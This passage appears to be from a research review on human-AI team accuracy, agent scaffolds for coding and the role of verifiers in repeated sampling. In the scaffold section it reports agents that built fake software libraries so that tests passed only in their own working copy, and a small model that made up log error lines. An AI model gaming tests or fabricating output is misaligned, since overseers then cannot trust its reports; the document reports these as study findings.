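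Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the override condition in a general form for yes-or-no decisions. They say Human Correction holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the person against the AI. Algorithmic Correction is the same condition with the roles reversed. Their first theorem shows that a team that keeps any answer its members share beats both members if and only if both kinds of correction hold. When the AI is the more accurate member, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient by itself.

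A further theorem drops the assumption about shared answers. In each direction, good overrides must then outnumber bad ones by more than the net loss from rejecting shared answers, which is the number of right ones the team spoils minus the number of wrong ones it corrects. Both theorems rest on counting cases, so they hold whether or not the errors are independent, but they cannot be used to predict whether a team will succeed. A 2025 "no free lunch" theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg shows that average accuracies are not enough for that either. Someone who knew only the figures of 90 and 70 per cent could do no better than follow the AI every time.

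The person therefore needs a way to tell when to choose their own answer over the AI's, and confidence is the obvious candidate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study every rule that combines two answers and two confidence ratings, but not discussions in which the members reach a new answer together. In their model, each member receives a noisy, normally distributed signal whose mean depends on the true answer. Metacognitive sensitivity is the distance between the two possible means relative to the noise. A member with high sensitivity tends to be confident when right and unsure when wrong.

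Their main theorem is that some confidence-based rule can beat both members if and only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold. Intuitively, when errors are highly correlated, the members rarely disagree, and when they do, usually neither has much evidence. A second theorem is that the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the difference between the members' sensitivities.

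The explicit formulas apply only when accuracy is close to chance. For two equally accurate members near 50 per cent, the threshold is approximately their accuracy. Above about 62 per cent, the formula gives a threshold greater than 1, which no correlation can reach. For the pair in the worked example, it gives 1.43. The lower bound on the gain can also be impossibly high. If the better member is right 90 per cent of the time and the sensitivities differ by 1, the formula gives a lower bound of 20 points, but accuracy can rise by only 10.

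The data support the direction of both effects. Guo and colleagues combined the recorded answers of people and image classifiers in 4,000 pairs. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average over their better member, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. Gains also rose from 2.1 points in the third of pairs with the most similar sensitivities to 5.8 in the third with the least similar. However, a formula combined these answers, whereas people who see an AI's answer have to weigh it themselves.

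Campagner and colleagues report counts of how doctors did this in seven clinical data sets. The doctors answered on their own first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table, calculated from those counts, show the share of disagreements in which the doctor kept the first answer.

| Task | Doctors | AI | Together | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
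| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |

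Three of the seven teams beat both members, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was stronger and the team's accuracy fell between the two. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts suggest a different explanation. In those four tasks, the doctors rarely gave up a right answer, but they kept most of their wrong ones when the AI was right. Ignoring good advice lowered their accuracy more than accepting bad advice did. Asking them to commit to an answer first may have encouraged this.

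### What 106 experiments found

The same pattern appears in a much larger body of work. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 resulting effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

On average, the teams did worse than their stronger member working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The AI usually helped the person, though, and the teams did better than the human alone (g = +0.64).

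When the human was better than the AI, the team beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People alone scored 55 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews and 81 per cent at classifying birds, while the teams scored 69 and 90 per cent. If the human and AI errors on the birds were independent, at least one member would have been right about 95 per cent of the time, and the teams would have captured most of the possible gain.

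Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The same reversal could occur if people simply tend to keep their own answers, as the doctors reading knee scans did. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this habit would do little harm when the person was the stronger member but a lot when the AI was. Both explanations imply that it will get harder for teams to beat their AI as models improve.

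The average is a poor guide to any particular team, because results varied greatly and very little of the variation came from sampling error. Teams choosing among fixed options did worse than their better member (−0.27), while teams creating text, images or other open-ended content did somewhat better (+0.19). The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers.

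A more serious complaint is that participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the estimated effect compared with the better member was +0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31, with an interval entirely below zero.

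None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else could account for the difference, but feedback is a plausible explanation. One of the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had played more than 10,000 engine games. A study participant who answers 30 questions without seeing the correct answers cannot learn an AI's weaknesses in the same way.

### Stock orders and mixed questions

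The clearest recent success is an experiment in managing stock. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants in a classroom decide how much of a product to order in each period. Ordering too little lost sales, and ordering too much incurred storage costs. In one condition, participants saw a standard ordering formula's recommendation. In another, they saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that had consulted the formula. The model also made the ordering decisions without a person.

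On a normalised profit scale, people with the formula scored 0.466, the model alone 0.482 and people with the model 0.534. The better of the two baselines in each of the three test cases averaged 0.484, so the team's gain over that was 10.2 per cent. The "human alone" baseline was harder to beat than an unaided person would be, because it included a formula.

The average score could rise even if nobody benefited from the partnership. Weak players might copy the model while strong players ignored it, so that each person merely matched the better of the two. Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody played the same case both with and without the model. Instead, they compared the distribution of people's scores with the model to the distribution expected if each person took the better of their own result and the model's. If 80 per cent of people would score below some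 level by taking the better result, but only 40 per cent score below it when working with the model, at least 40 per cent must have gained. The largest such gap implies that at least 30 to 60 per cent of people benefited, depending on the case. With only about 23 people per group in each case, chance tends to enlarge the biggest gap, so the true minimum may be lower.

The participants' orders suggest how they helped. They departed from the model's advice most after sudden jumps in demand. In one case, some shipments never arrived, but the formula still counted them as on their way. The model did not always detect this, and people ordered more than it recommended. Baek and colleagues conclude that the person and the model used the same kind of reasoning about context but missed different things. The two were also almost equally good at the game, and a team needs the least skill at settling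 disagreements when its members are evenly matched. Because an order is a quantity, a person can also adjust the model's figure without rejecting it.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested combinations without these favourable conditions, using questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9 per cent of the test questions. The majority answer of up to three people, recruited online without regard to expertise, was right on 49.9 per cent. A program decided which answer to accept based on how confident the model and the people were. The best version scored 69.3 per cent, but the study was much too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the model from chance.

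People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. The figure would have been about 15 per cent if their errors had been independent, but people and the model tended to miss the same questions, which removed much of the potential gain. Choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would still have brought the combination to about 78 per cent accuracy. The program fell far short of this because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

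Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which may be due to chance, on those it had got wrong. People improved mostly by accepting good suggestions, which cannot make a team much more accurate than its AI. Experts might have caught more errors, particularly on the graduate-level science questions.

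### Doctors working with language models

Trials with doctors answer the objection about expertise, at least for medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing one with citations from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts imply that CORA alone was about 87.5 per cent accurate, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

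The numbers are close to those in the worked example. CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 of the 736 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. To beat CORA, the physicians therefore had to reject its wrong answers about 3.6 times as readily as its right ones. They rejected 65 per cent of the wrong answers and 36 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of 1.8, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not nearly well enough to beat CORA.

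Citations made the physicians trust CORA more but not much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, they rejected 35 per cent of its wrong answers and 23 per cent of its right ones. When none did, they rejected 92 per cent of the wrong answers and 66 per cent of the right ones. Even without that apparent support, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one side had the correct answer, so accepting its advice would still have been the better policy. The questions came from public benchmarks, which the underlying model may have encountered in training, so CORA's lead over physicians could be smaller on new cases.

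Other trials found similar results with different ways of working together. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each made a diagnosis, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the model gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90 per cent, but its lead over the teams was not statistically significant.

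That is a considerable improvement on a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. Access to a language model made almost no difference to physicians' scores (76 per cent with it and 74 without), but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. How a model presents its advice also matters, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In that radiology experiment, a standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either difference could be due to chance.

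All these tasks required a diagnosis or a choice of answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead examined written plans for tests, treatment and follow-up, which can include ideas from both the doctor and the model. In a randomised study with 101 American physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with the assistant and left out many of its good recommendations.

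Wu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the assistant's. This is the best evidence from medicine that doctors still had something to add to a strong model. However, the result was calculated rather than observed, and the assistant's score reflects how these physicians used it. The same model might have scored higher with a fuller description of the case and a better prompt.

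### Dividing a project

An advocate of combined systems could reply that most of these experiments test the wrong arrangement, because the person and the AI answer the same question and someone then has to choose between their answers. The argument for combined systems is about dividing a project so that each does what the other cannot. For example, if a person decides which tournament to enter and an engine finds the moves, they have no disagreements to settle about either job.

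Vaccaro and colleagues make much the same point about their own evidence. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Across those three, the average effect against the better member was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The analysis also had to exclude tasks that the person or the AI could not attempt alone, because there would be no solo score to compare with the team's. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that people and AI combine best when each does the work it is better at. He adds that this depends less on assigning subtasks than on redesigning the whole process.

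The two recent studies of stock orders and mixed questions each tried dividing the work between person and model. Baek and colleagues let the language model place all the orders while the person gave it strategic guidance every four periods. This is close to the thesis's proposal that a person set the direction and a machine carry out the work. The guided model scored 0.464, slightly below its 0.482 without guidance and well below the 0.534 of people who made each decision themselves. The participants could evidently improve individual orders, but general advice at fixed intervals didn't convey well what they had noticed.

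Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and send people the ones on which it was least confident. The model then assembled the final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search. It fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and to zero on all three sets of deception questions. The model had divided the deception questions by their surface content. It produced subtasks about gardening for a conversation about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving deceptively. These results come from a small set of the hardest questions, but they show that a bad division can leave the main question out of the subtasks.

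Even when a person and an AI divide a project, someone has to accept or reject each finished part. A person who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones will make the same mistakes when checking its share of the work. Checking is easier if the parts come with tests, or if errors show up when the parts fail to fit together. The experiments on shared questions provide neither kind of help, which makes them a hard test of human judgment. Their results apply best to projects in which a person has to judge the AI's work by reading it.

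Of the functions that make up agency, the experiments mostly cover selecting and checking, on questions that take minutes. They provide little evidence on whether a person improves a project that lasts for weeks by planning it, changing course when a result is disappointing or noticing that the original question was a poor one. To find out, researchers would have to give the same complete projects to people, AI agents and mixed teams, have independent judges assess the results, and count the hours spent. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual definition ignores both the size of a gain and the work it took, so a team that is slightly more accurate after a day of human work counts the same as one that is much more accurate after a minute.

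Choosing goals is even harder to test this way. Complementarity is defined by comparing errors on questions with known answers, but the question of which disease to study or which theorem to try to prove has no known answer. A person might contribute most by choosing such problems well, and none of these experiments could have detected that.

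## Software scaffolds that plan, remember and act for a model

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so its scaffold has to do part of the job that a human partner does for a chess engine. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a scaffold into six parts, which turn events into text the model can read, decide what goes into each prompt, run the loop, carry out the model's commands, store files and records, and check or restrict what the model does.

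### One repair from start to finish

Flipt is an open-source program that developers use to switch features of their software on and off. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real projects, requires an agent to replace an old Flipt setting, which turned on the request-tracing tool Jaeger, with a single group of settings for all tracing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) corrected the collection and reported how agents did on this task before and after. A run with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, would go roughly as follows.

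1. The scaffold sends the model the task description and some standing instructions.
2. The model writes a short note on what it intends to do, then a shell command, such as a search for every file that mentions the old setting.
3. The scaffold runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and returns the output.
4. The model edits the code in the same way, command by command. It also edits a sample settings file that the project's own tests read.
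5. The model runs the tests. If one fails, it reads the error message and edits the code again.
6. When the model judges the work finished, it prints a fixed phrase, which the documentation of EvalScope, a testing tool that copies this loop, also describes. The scaffold submits the changes as a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the model has never seen.

The task description supplies the goal, and nothing in the loop can correct a bad one. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, for a security scanner called Vuls, the description required agents to keep application names exactly as the system returned them, but a hidden test accepted only "Sample" for an application stored as "Sample.app". No agent solved the task until engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, and then all five systems did. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 141 of the original 731 tasks because the tests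 enforced requirements missing from the descriptions.

mini-SWE-agent leaves planning to the model. Other scaffolds require a written plan, which helps only if the plan is good enough to use. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, describe a scaffold for models small enough to run on a laptop. It can pass separate items of a plan to helper agents, but only once the plan has at least four open items. A model with about 2 billion parameters wrote such short, general plans that the feature never came into use.

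The scaffold lets the model act, and errors in those actions are often mundane. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that a model repairing software made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's main folder. The mistakes stopped after the engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths.

A scaffold can also cause errors when it returns a command's output to the model. To save space, Mingbird shows small models only the last 2,500 characters and suggests saving longer output to a file. In one test, a log contained three error lines about 4,600 characters from the end. The small model did not follow the suggestion and made up three plausible error lines. It scored 0.35 on this task with the cut and 1.00 without it.

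The memory of mini-SWE-agent is its whole history, with each step added to the messages that the model receives next. This history is easy to inspect, but during a long repair it can exceed the model's context window. A scaffold must then drop or summarise old steps, and the reasons for an early choice may be lost. Richer scaffolds save notes and files outside the conversation, which works if the model looks them up at the right moment.

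Tests do much of the checking. Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success when scaffold, programming language and length of run were held constant. But tests can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. On the Flipt task, Claude Opus 5 had edited the sample settings file, as every correct solution must. The original grading program needed to change the same file, could not, and recorded a failure. This fault wrongly failed 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 across the collection. In a different Flipt task, a storage function that stored nothing would have passed the tests. A few agents also built fake versions of software libraries they could not download. With these fakes, the tests passed in the agent's own working copy but failed in a clean one.

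A model working in a loop can correct its errors, but it may also get stuck repeating them. Small models may issue the same command dozens of times, so Mingbird sends a reminder after five consecutive uses of one tool and eventually disables the tool if the calls stay identical. Larger models have a milder form of the problem. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Some scaffolds instead produce several patches and select one, which helps only if a test or score ranks them reliably.

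The model can also stop at the wrong time or in the wrong way. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that recorded their changes in the project's history too early and then submitted an empty patch. Adding a check just before submission raised the pass rate by over 2 per cent. Such checks help small models far more. When Wang and Huang switched off five of the six checks that Mingbird runs after a model reports that it has finished, the average score of a 2-billion-parameter model on 18 new tasks fell from 0.861 to 0.710. They also put similar advice in the prompt under every scaffold they compared, but the rival scaffolds did not catch up, so the software was performing a function that the model did not perform even when asked.

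### Who does the planning

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which engineers fix the order of steps in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Agentless, a scaffold for software repairs, is a workflow that always has the model locate the faulty code, write a repair and validate it. Its engineers planned these steps before seeing any particular bug. In mini-SWE-agent, the model makes the plan and can change it after any command.

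The engineers' plan helped a lot when models planned badly. Guo and colleagues collected results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks in Python. GPT-4o solved 38.8 per cent of them with Agentless, which follows the engineers' plan, and 23.2 per cent with SWE-agent, a loop with its own editing tools. The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8 per cent with Agentless, about the same as with the better loops. Later Claude models scored much higher in loops, but Guo and colleagues list no Agentless results for them, so it is unclear how much letting the model plan contributed.

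Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more, and an early error can lead to others. Many scaffolds combine the two, with an engineer requiring a plan and a review and the model deciding what they contain.

### How much the scaffold adds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of five models under three scaffolds. It used 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a plain loop, the second gave separate prompts to a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh conversation. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent in the plain loop and 84 per cent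 with the planner, actor and rater.

Planning probably does not account for all 28 points. The plain loop had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. The 28-point figure also excludes many Opus runs that a software fault stopped under the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning throughout to control costs, so a scaffold that required a written plan may have restored something the models would normally do unprompted.

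The runs do suggest that structure helped the models correct errors. Averaged over the five models, the plain loop made 22 tool calls per harder question and the planning scaffolds made 6 to 9. After a tool error, the plain loop still reached the right answer 38 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater and 51 per cent for the one with a plan written in advance. The difference in tools could have contributed here too.

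Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in success, the model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. Most of the rest was run-to-run variation.

A share of variance can make a useful difference look negligible, because each run either succeeds or fails and much of the variation comes from the tasks and luck. Averaged over the models, the three scaffolds scored 92.2, 94.3 and 95.2 per cent, and this 3-point range accounts for the 0.3 per cent. Even the 28-point gap on GAIA would explain only about 9 per cent of the variance. If half the runs used each scaffold, the overall success rate would be 70 per cent and the variance of a single result 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each scaffold's average would be 0.14 from the overall average, so the difference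 between scaffolds would contribute 0.14², or about 0.02, of that 0.21. The two studies still disagree, but by much less than they appear to when 28 points is compared with 0.3 per cent.

The scaffold affected the number of tokens used more than the pass rate. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under the scaffold Pi and 2.6 million under mini-SWE-agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task, while pass rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points.

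A simple scaffold can also do nearly as well as an elaborate one. The maintainers of SWE-bench use mini-SWE-agent to compare models because it adds no special structure. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 384 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenHands, which adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session, solved 388. The table shows these results alongside others that Guo and colleagues collected for command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) and tasks on working copies of websites (WebArena).

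| Benchmark | Model | Lowest | Highest | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | Planning, roles and tools |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | Three loops, all with a shell |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | The same three loops |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | A 100-line loop and a far richer one |
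| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | Public entries from different teams |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 13.1% | 54.6% | No scaffold and a specialised one |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. GPT-4o had no scaffold in its lower WebArena result, so the gap partly reflects whether it could use the websites properly. In the programming comparisons, even the simplest scaffold could run commands and tests, so a richer one could add only convenience and better control.

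The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. Software repair produces error messages and test results that help the model choose its next step, whereas a wrong turn in a web search may give no sign of being wrong. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 were also so high that they left little room for improvement. GLM-5.3 did about equally well under every scaffold, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under Pi than under the other two, a gap that no one could have predicted from Pi's results with GLM-5.3.

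A model can get the same average score with two scaffolds but solve different tasks with each. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent under each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best available scaffold for each task after seeing the results would have solved every task. Some of this is luck, since an agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next with nothing changed. Choosing in advance would require a way to predict which scaffold suits each task.

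### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

If models gradually take over planning and checking, the choice of scaffold should matter less as they improve, but results on SWE-bench Verified show little sign of this once the lowest score in each group is set aside. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet span 20 points, from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 under publicly available scaffolds span only 4.4. The 33.6 per cent comes from a June 2024 version of SWE-agent, possibly with an earlier release of the model, and the other five Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores lie within 4.6 points of each other. The newer range also mixes two models, because its lowest score belongs to Opus 4.

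To test the idea, Starace preregistered the prediction that the strongest models would show the smallest gaps between scaffolds. On GAIA's easier questions, excluding runs that the software fault had stopped, the gap for Anthropic's models did shrink with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for Opus, the strongest model, so Starace rejected the prediction.

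A large gap between scaffolds does not necessarily mean that a model needs one. Haiku's large gap on the easier questions arose mainly because writing a plan in advance lowered its accuracy to about 23 per cent. A weak model's own bad plan can hurt its performance, while a stronger model may be better able to use the structure. Other strong models did not repeat Opus's result. On the harder questions, the gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The experiment therefore refutes a general rule that scaffolds matter less to stronger models, but does not establish that they matter more.

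The clearest case of a model that needs its scaffold is a very small one. Wang and Huang compared their scaffold, Mingbird, with three others on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or fixing a bug. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 under Mingbird and 0.271 under the best rival. Of its 54 runs under the rivals, 53 stopped within two minutes, although they were allowed at least 90. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.941 and 0.896. Mingbird's lead did not shrink steadily as models grew, since it was larger at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion. Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks themselves, and the rival scaffolds were mostly designed for large models. Still, a lead of 0.55 at the smallest size is hard to attribute to the choice of tasks alone.

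It may help to distinguish control, where a scaffold guides the model's decisions, from access, where it lets the model act. A reminder to check for a missing file stops being useful once the model checks unprompted, and the results with small and large models are consistent with this. But even the strongest model needs software to run a test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, public entries that used the same recent model still differed by 14 to 21 points, although their settings and budgets also varied.

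### Scaffolds written by models

Models can now both use and write scaffolds. In ReCreate, one agent reads the records of another agent's runs, looks for the causes of failure and rewrites the scaffold's rules, tools, workflow and memory. Hao and colleagues give the example of agents that judged a statistical model by its accuracy on its training data. The underlying language model was able to set data aside for validation but did not do so reliably. A rule in the scaffold can make it do so consistently.

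Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The weaker model answered questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote a scaffold and revised it after seeing the weaker model's errors. The weaker model averaged 0.49 over four benchmarks on its own and 0.76 with the scaffolds. It scored 0.91 with the best of these, written by GPT-5.5, and 0.94 with a scaffold designed by people.

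Much of the gain came from taking work away from the weak model, GPT-5.4-mini. Scaffolds that answered more questions in ordinary code, without calling the model, tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). One scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question this way and scored 0.88. Opus had worked out a procedure for answering such questions and stored it as a program, so the score does not measure GPT-5.4-mini's ability.

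An opening book does something similar for a chess engine, but it doesn't help once the game reaches a position the book doesn't cover. Agentless also stores a plan made in advance, but the plan is very general and contains nothing about Flipt or any other project. It is useful to distinguish stored work by how far it carries over to other tasks. A loop that runs tests and returns the errors can help a model check and correct a repair that nobody foresaw, unlike code that recognises the format of a benchmark question and computes the answer.

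Most scaffolds in the experiment fell between these cases. On average, code answered about 94 per cent of the questions on one benchmark but only 36 per cent on another that involved free-form dialogue. A scaffold written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 left more than half of all questions to the weak model and still scored 0.87, almost as high as the scaffold that never called the model. The correlation also partly reflects differences between builders, since a stronger builder may write both more code and better instructions for the model.

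The scaffolds could also lower a model's scores. Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.76 without a scaffold and gained 0.11 on average with one. Nearly all of its gain came from the benchmark that code could answer most easily. It did worse with the scaffold in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already been doing well.

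A scaffold written by a stronger model is weak evidence that narrow systems can add up to a general one, because the combination includes the work of a builder that was already more general. GPT-5.4-mini's scaffolds for itself are more interesting because they raised its average from 0.49 to between 0.66 and 0.71 with no stronger model involved, though it did have the sample answers to learn from. It may have gained better control of its own work or just a stock of solutions. Testing which would require running the finished scaffolds on a kind of question not in the samples, but Qian and colleagues drew their test questions from the same four benchmarks as the samples.

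## Why cheap checking decides what can be combined

A software agent can recover from writing a bad patch if a test catches it, because its scaffold can have the model try again. In this method, called generate-and-check, one part proposes answers and a *verifier* (a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or a person) checks whether each one is acceptable. If the verifier is accurate and takes little time or money to use, the combination can be reliable even when most proposals are wrong. Adding more proposals may achieve very little when checking is slow or inaccurate.

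### Many tries and one verifier

Suppose a model gets a problem right with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and a 95 per cent chance in about 300. This doesn't help someone who can't tell which of the 300 answers are right. A verifier that accepts every right answer and no wrong ones would make the model and verifier together about 95 per cent reliable.

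Most verifiers accept some wrong answers. Let f be the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and suppose it still accepts every right one. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p at 1 per cent and f at 2 per cent, only 34 per cent of accepted answers are right, because the false positive rate is twice the rate at which this model produces right answers. Out of 10,000 tries, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong, and the verifier accepts the 100 along with 198 of the wrong ones. If f is 0.1 per cent, it accepts only about 10 wrong answers, and 91 per cent of accepted answers are right. More sampling doesn't raise either percentage, because it adds right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion.

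Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects in one formula. If a system picks at random among its accepted answers, its chance of submitting a right one after N tries is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that a single try is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. In the example with f at 2 per cent, s is about 3 per cent. After 100 tries the system has accepted something 95 per cent of the time, but it submits a right answer only 32 per cent of the time, and no number of tries can take it past 34.

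Rejecting right answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half the right ones, roughly twice as many tries make up for it. That remedy isn't available when only one try is possible. In data that Iyengar analysed, a software agent solved 32.5 per cent of its tasks with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through a language model that judged the patches lowered the figure to 25.1 per cent, because the filter rejected good patches and there were no other attempts to replace them.

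### What repeated attempts achieve

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much weak models gain from repeated attempts. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the real software issues in SWE-bench Lite. With 250 attempts it solved 56 per cent, while the best system at the time solved 43 per cent in one attempt. Repetition could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39.

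Software issues come with tests, but the mathematics problems in the MATH benchmark have no automatic verifier. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 tries per problem, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. Over the same range of tries, the largest improvement in the final score was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

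The 56 per cent on SWE-bench Lite is somewhat inflated because the same tests selected and graded the patches, so a wrong patch that passed would have counted as a solution. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs using the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and graded them using much larger test suites. In one task, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the ordinary tests could not detect because their lists contained only whole numbers.

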